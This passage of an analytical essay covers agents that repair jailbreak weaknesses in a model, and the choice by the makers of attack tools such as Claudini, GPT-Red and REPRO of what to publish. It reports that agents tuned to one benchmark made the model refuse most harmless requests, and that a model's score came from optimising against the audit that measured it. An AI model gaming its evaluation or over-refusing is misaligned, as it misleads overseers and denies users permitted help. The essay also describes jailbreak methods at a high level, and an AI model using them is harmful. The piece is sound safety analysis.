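A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of the gap to 1.0. For jailbreaks, the agents had to improve on three kinds of attack at once: adversarial suffixes, role-play and reworded requests. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. Closing 90%, 90% and 10% of the three gaps gives about 43%, while an ordinary average would give 63%.

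The agents proposed 152 methods for jailbreaks, and the best closed 67% of the gap. For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid experienced safety researchers to propose methods for the same tests. The best of the researchers' seven ideas closed 10%, and the agents beat that result after 14.5 hours.

The comparison favored the agents. Each researcher had up to eight hours to write down an idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents saw a score after every attempt. Picking the best of about 150 noisy results also inflates the agents' figure, though luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 57 points. Five agents cost around $290 over 14.5 hours (about $4 an hour each), not counting the GPUs, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

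Giving the agents a researcher's idea to start from didn't help either. Chen and colleagues ran seven jailbreak teams with no human ideas, seven with one and seven with five. The teams with none finished slightly ahead, but the difference was within the margin of error.

Chen and colleagues used StrongREJECT for the held-out test because it contains a type of jailbreak that the agents had not trained against and grades replies differently. The agents' top method beat the original model on this test, but the size of the improvement appears only in a plot. The improvement also held when they applied a leading method to a different model with seven billion weights. They had chosen that method for its StrongREJECT score, so this second result is somewhat biased in its favor.

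The variety of attacks in training seems to have been essential. In another experiment, each of three teams of eight agents worked on a single jailbreak benchmark. A typical agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap on that benchmark, depending on the benchmark. But on benchmarks that a team had not seen, its winning method changed the score by an average of no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

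Using a single benchmark also encouraged the agents to make the model refuse more requests of every kind. On HarmBench, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for those that passed. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. Developers therefore need to report how a repaired model treats ordinary requests along with its attack success rate.

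The successful jailbreak repair also lowered the model's score on a test of following precise instructions by roughly 10 points. The model still passed the researchers' check for lost abilities, but with only 200 test prompts, the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a later version of the paper, removes "reliably" from the title and describes general capability as "largely" preserved.

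All the benchmarks were static, so their suffixes came from searches against other models or earlier versions. A new search against the repaired Phi-4-mini might find suffixes that work. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov and colleagues had an agent develop new attacks on their defence, which is a better way to test a repair.

The same approach may also work on much larger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, targeting all ten behaviours at once, and closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. But Sonnet was working to improve its score on the same automated audit that produced these figures, so some of the 65% may be specific to that audit.

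### Three release decisions

The teams behind these attack tools made different choices about what to publish.

| Project | Access the attack needs | Released | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Claudini* | Weights and gradients | Every attack algorithm and the test code | None of the algorithms |
| GPT-Red | Inputs and outputs | A description and test results | The model |
| REPRO | Inputs and outputs | Code, attack strategies and starting prompts | The full collection of successful attacks |

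OpenAI says it keeps GPT-Red separate from its public models so that malicious users can't get the attack abilities GPT-Red was trained to have. In *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, Constantin (2026) paraphrased OpenAI as saying the model is "too dangerous" for others to use, which is stronger than OpenAI's own wording. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that GPT-Red is not a product and that OpenAI will not release it.

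In *REPRO*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) describe a program that evolves jailbreaks in ordinary language. They report a 100% success rate on 36 models, but the search stops as soon as its own judge accepts a reply, so every mistaken acceptance counts as a success. They did not warn the models' developers before publishing, reasoning that the harmful requests came from public benchmarks and the techniques from published papers. They offer to send any developer the attacks on its models on request.

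Withholding the collection probably offers little protection, because anyone can run the released code and produce a new one. Newcomers would not have the store of earlier successful attacks that REPRO normally starts from, but they may not need it. When Alotaibi and Ahmed switched the store off, REPRO still succeeded on all 50 test requests to GPT-4o-mini and 49 of 50 to Llama-3.3-70B. They did not run the same test on newer models, where the store might matter more.

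### Who gains from publication

The case for publishing attacks is that defenders need strong ones to test against. The results of Nasr and colleagues show that designers can badly misjudge their own defences when they test them with weak attacks. *Claudini* also argues that the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone publishes them, and that secrecy only helps attackers who would find them anyway.

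There is less evidence that publishing this particular code helped. Shilov and colleagues used it to test their defence, but several of them had worked on *Claudini* and would have had the code without publication. Use by defenders unconnected to *Claudini* would be better evidence.

*Claudini* also argues that serious misuse is unlikely because its algorithms need the target's gradients and are not dramatically stronger than earlier methods. The need for gradients gives closed models some protection, since suffixes found on open models rarely transferred to frontier models in the 2026 injection study. It doesn't protect a company that runs an open-weight safeguard model, because an attacker can download the same weights. Older published methods already succeeded often against both of *Claudini*'s security targets, so the release worsened a problem that was already serious.

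The case for restricting code is that releasing it saves attackers work. Alotaibi and Ahmed list as advantages that REPRO runs on a single consumer graphics card and needs no specialist in attacks on machine learning. The low cost that lets a small company run tests also lets almost anyone afford to misuse the tool.

Published code also makes the next attack easier to develop. In *Claudini*, Claude did far better with working code for 33 earlier methods than with GCG alone, and such a library would help an attacker's agent as well as a defender's. Explanations may be even more reusable than code. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, explanations discovered on one model kept 88% of the success rate of those discovered on the target. This helps defenders patch several models, but it also helps attackers move from one model to another. None of these projects measured actual misuse, so any estimate of the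 harm is a judgement.

The benefit of keeping an attack secret depends largely on how hard it is to reproduce. Claude and Kimi K2.6 arrived at the same algorithm in separate *Claudini* runs, using ordinary subscriptions and a few data-centre GPUs, so keeping that algorithm secret would probably have delayed other people only briefly. GPT-Red took computing power that few organisations could afford, so withholding it keeps attackers from using a model that few could reproduce. But it also means outsiders can't check OpenAI's 0.05% figure or use GPT-Red to test their own defences. OpenAI could reduce this problem by running GPT-Red on other developers' systems and sharing the results with them, without releasing the model.

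The developer of a closed model can fix a weakness for every user before anyone publishes the details. Developers of open-weight models can release a better version, but they can't recall or repair the copies people have already downloaded, so a published attack will keep working on those copies for as long as someone runs them. Delaying publication of such an attack helps only if operators learn of the problem and switch to a safer version in the meantime, so researchers have good reason to warn operators before releasing the code.
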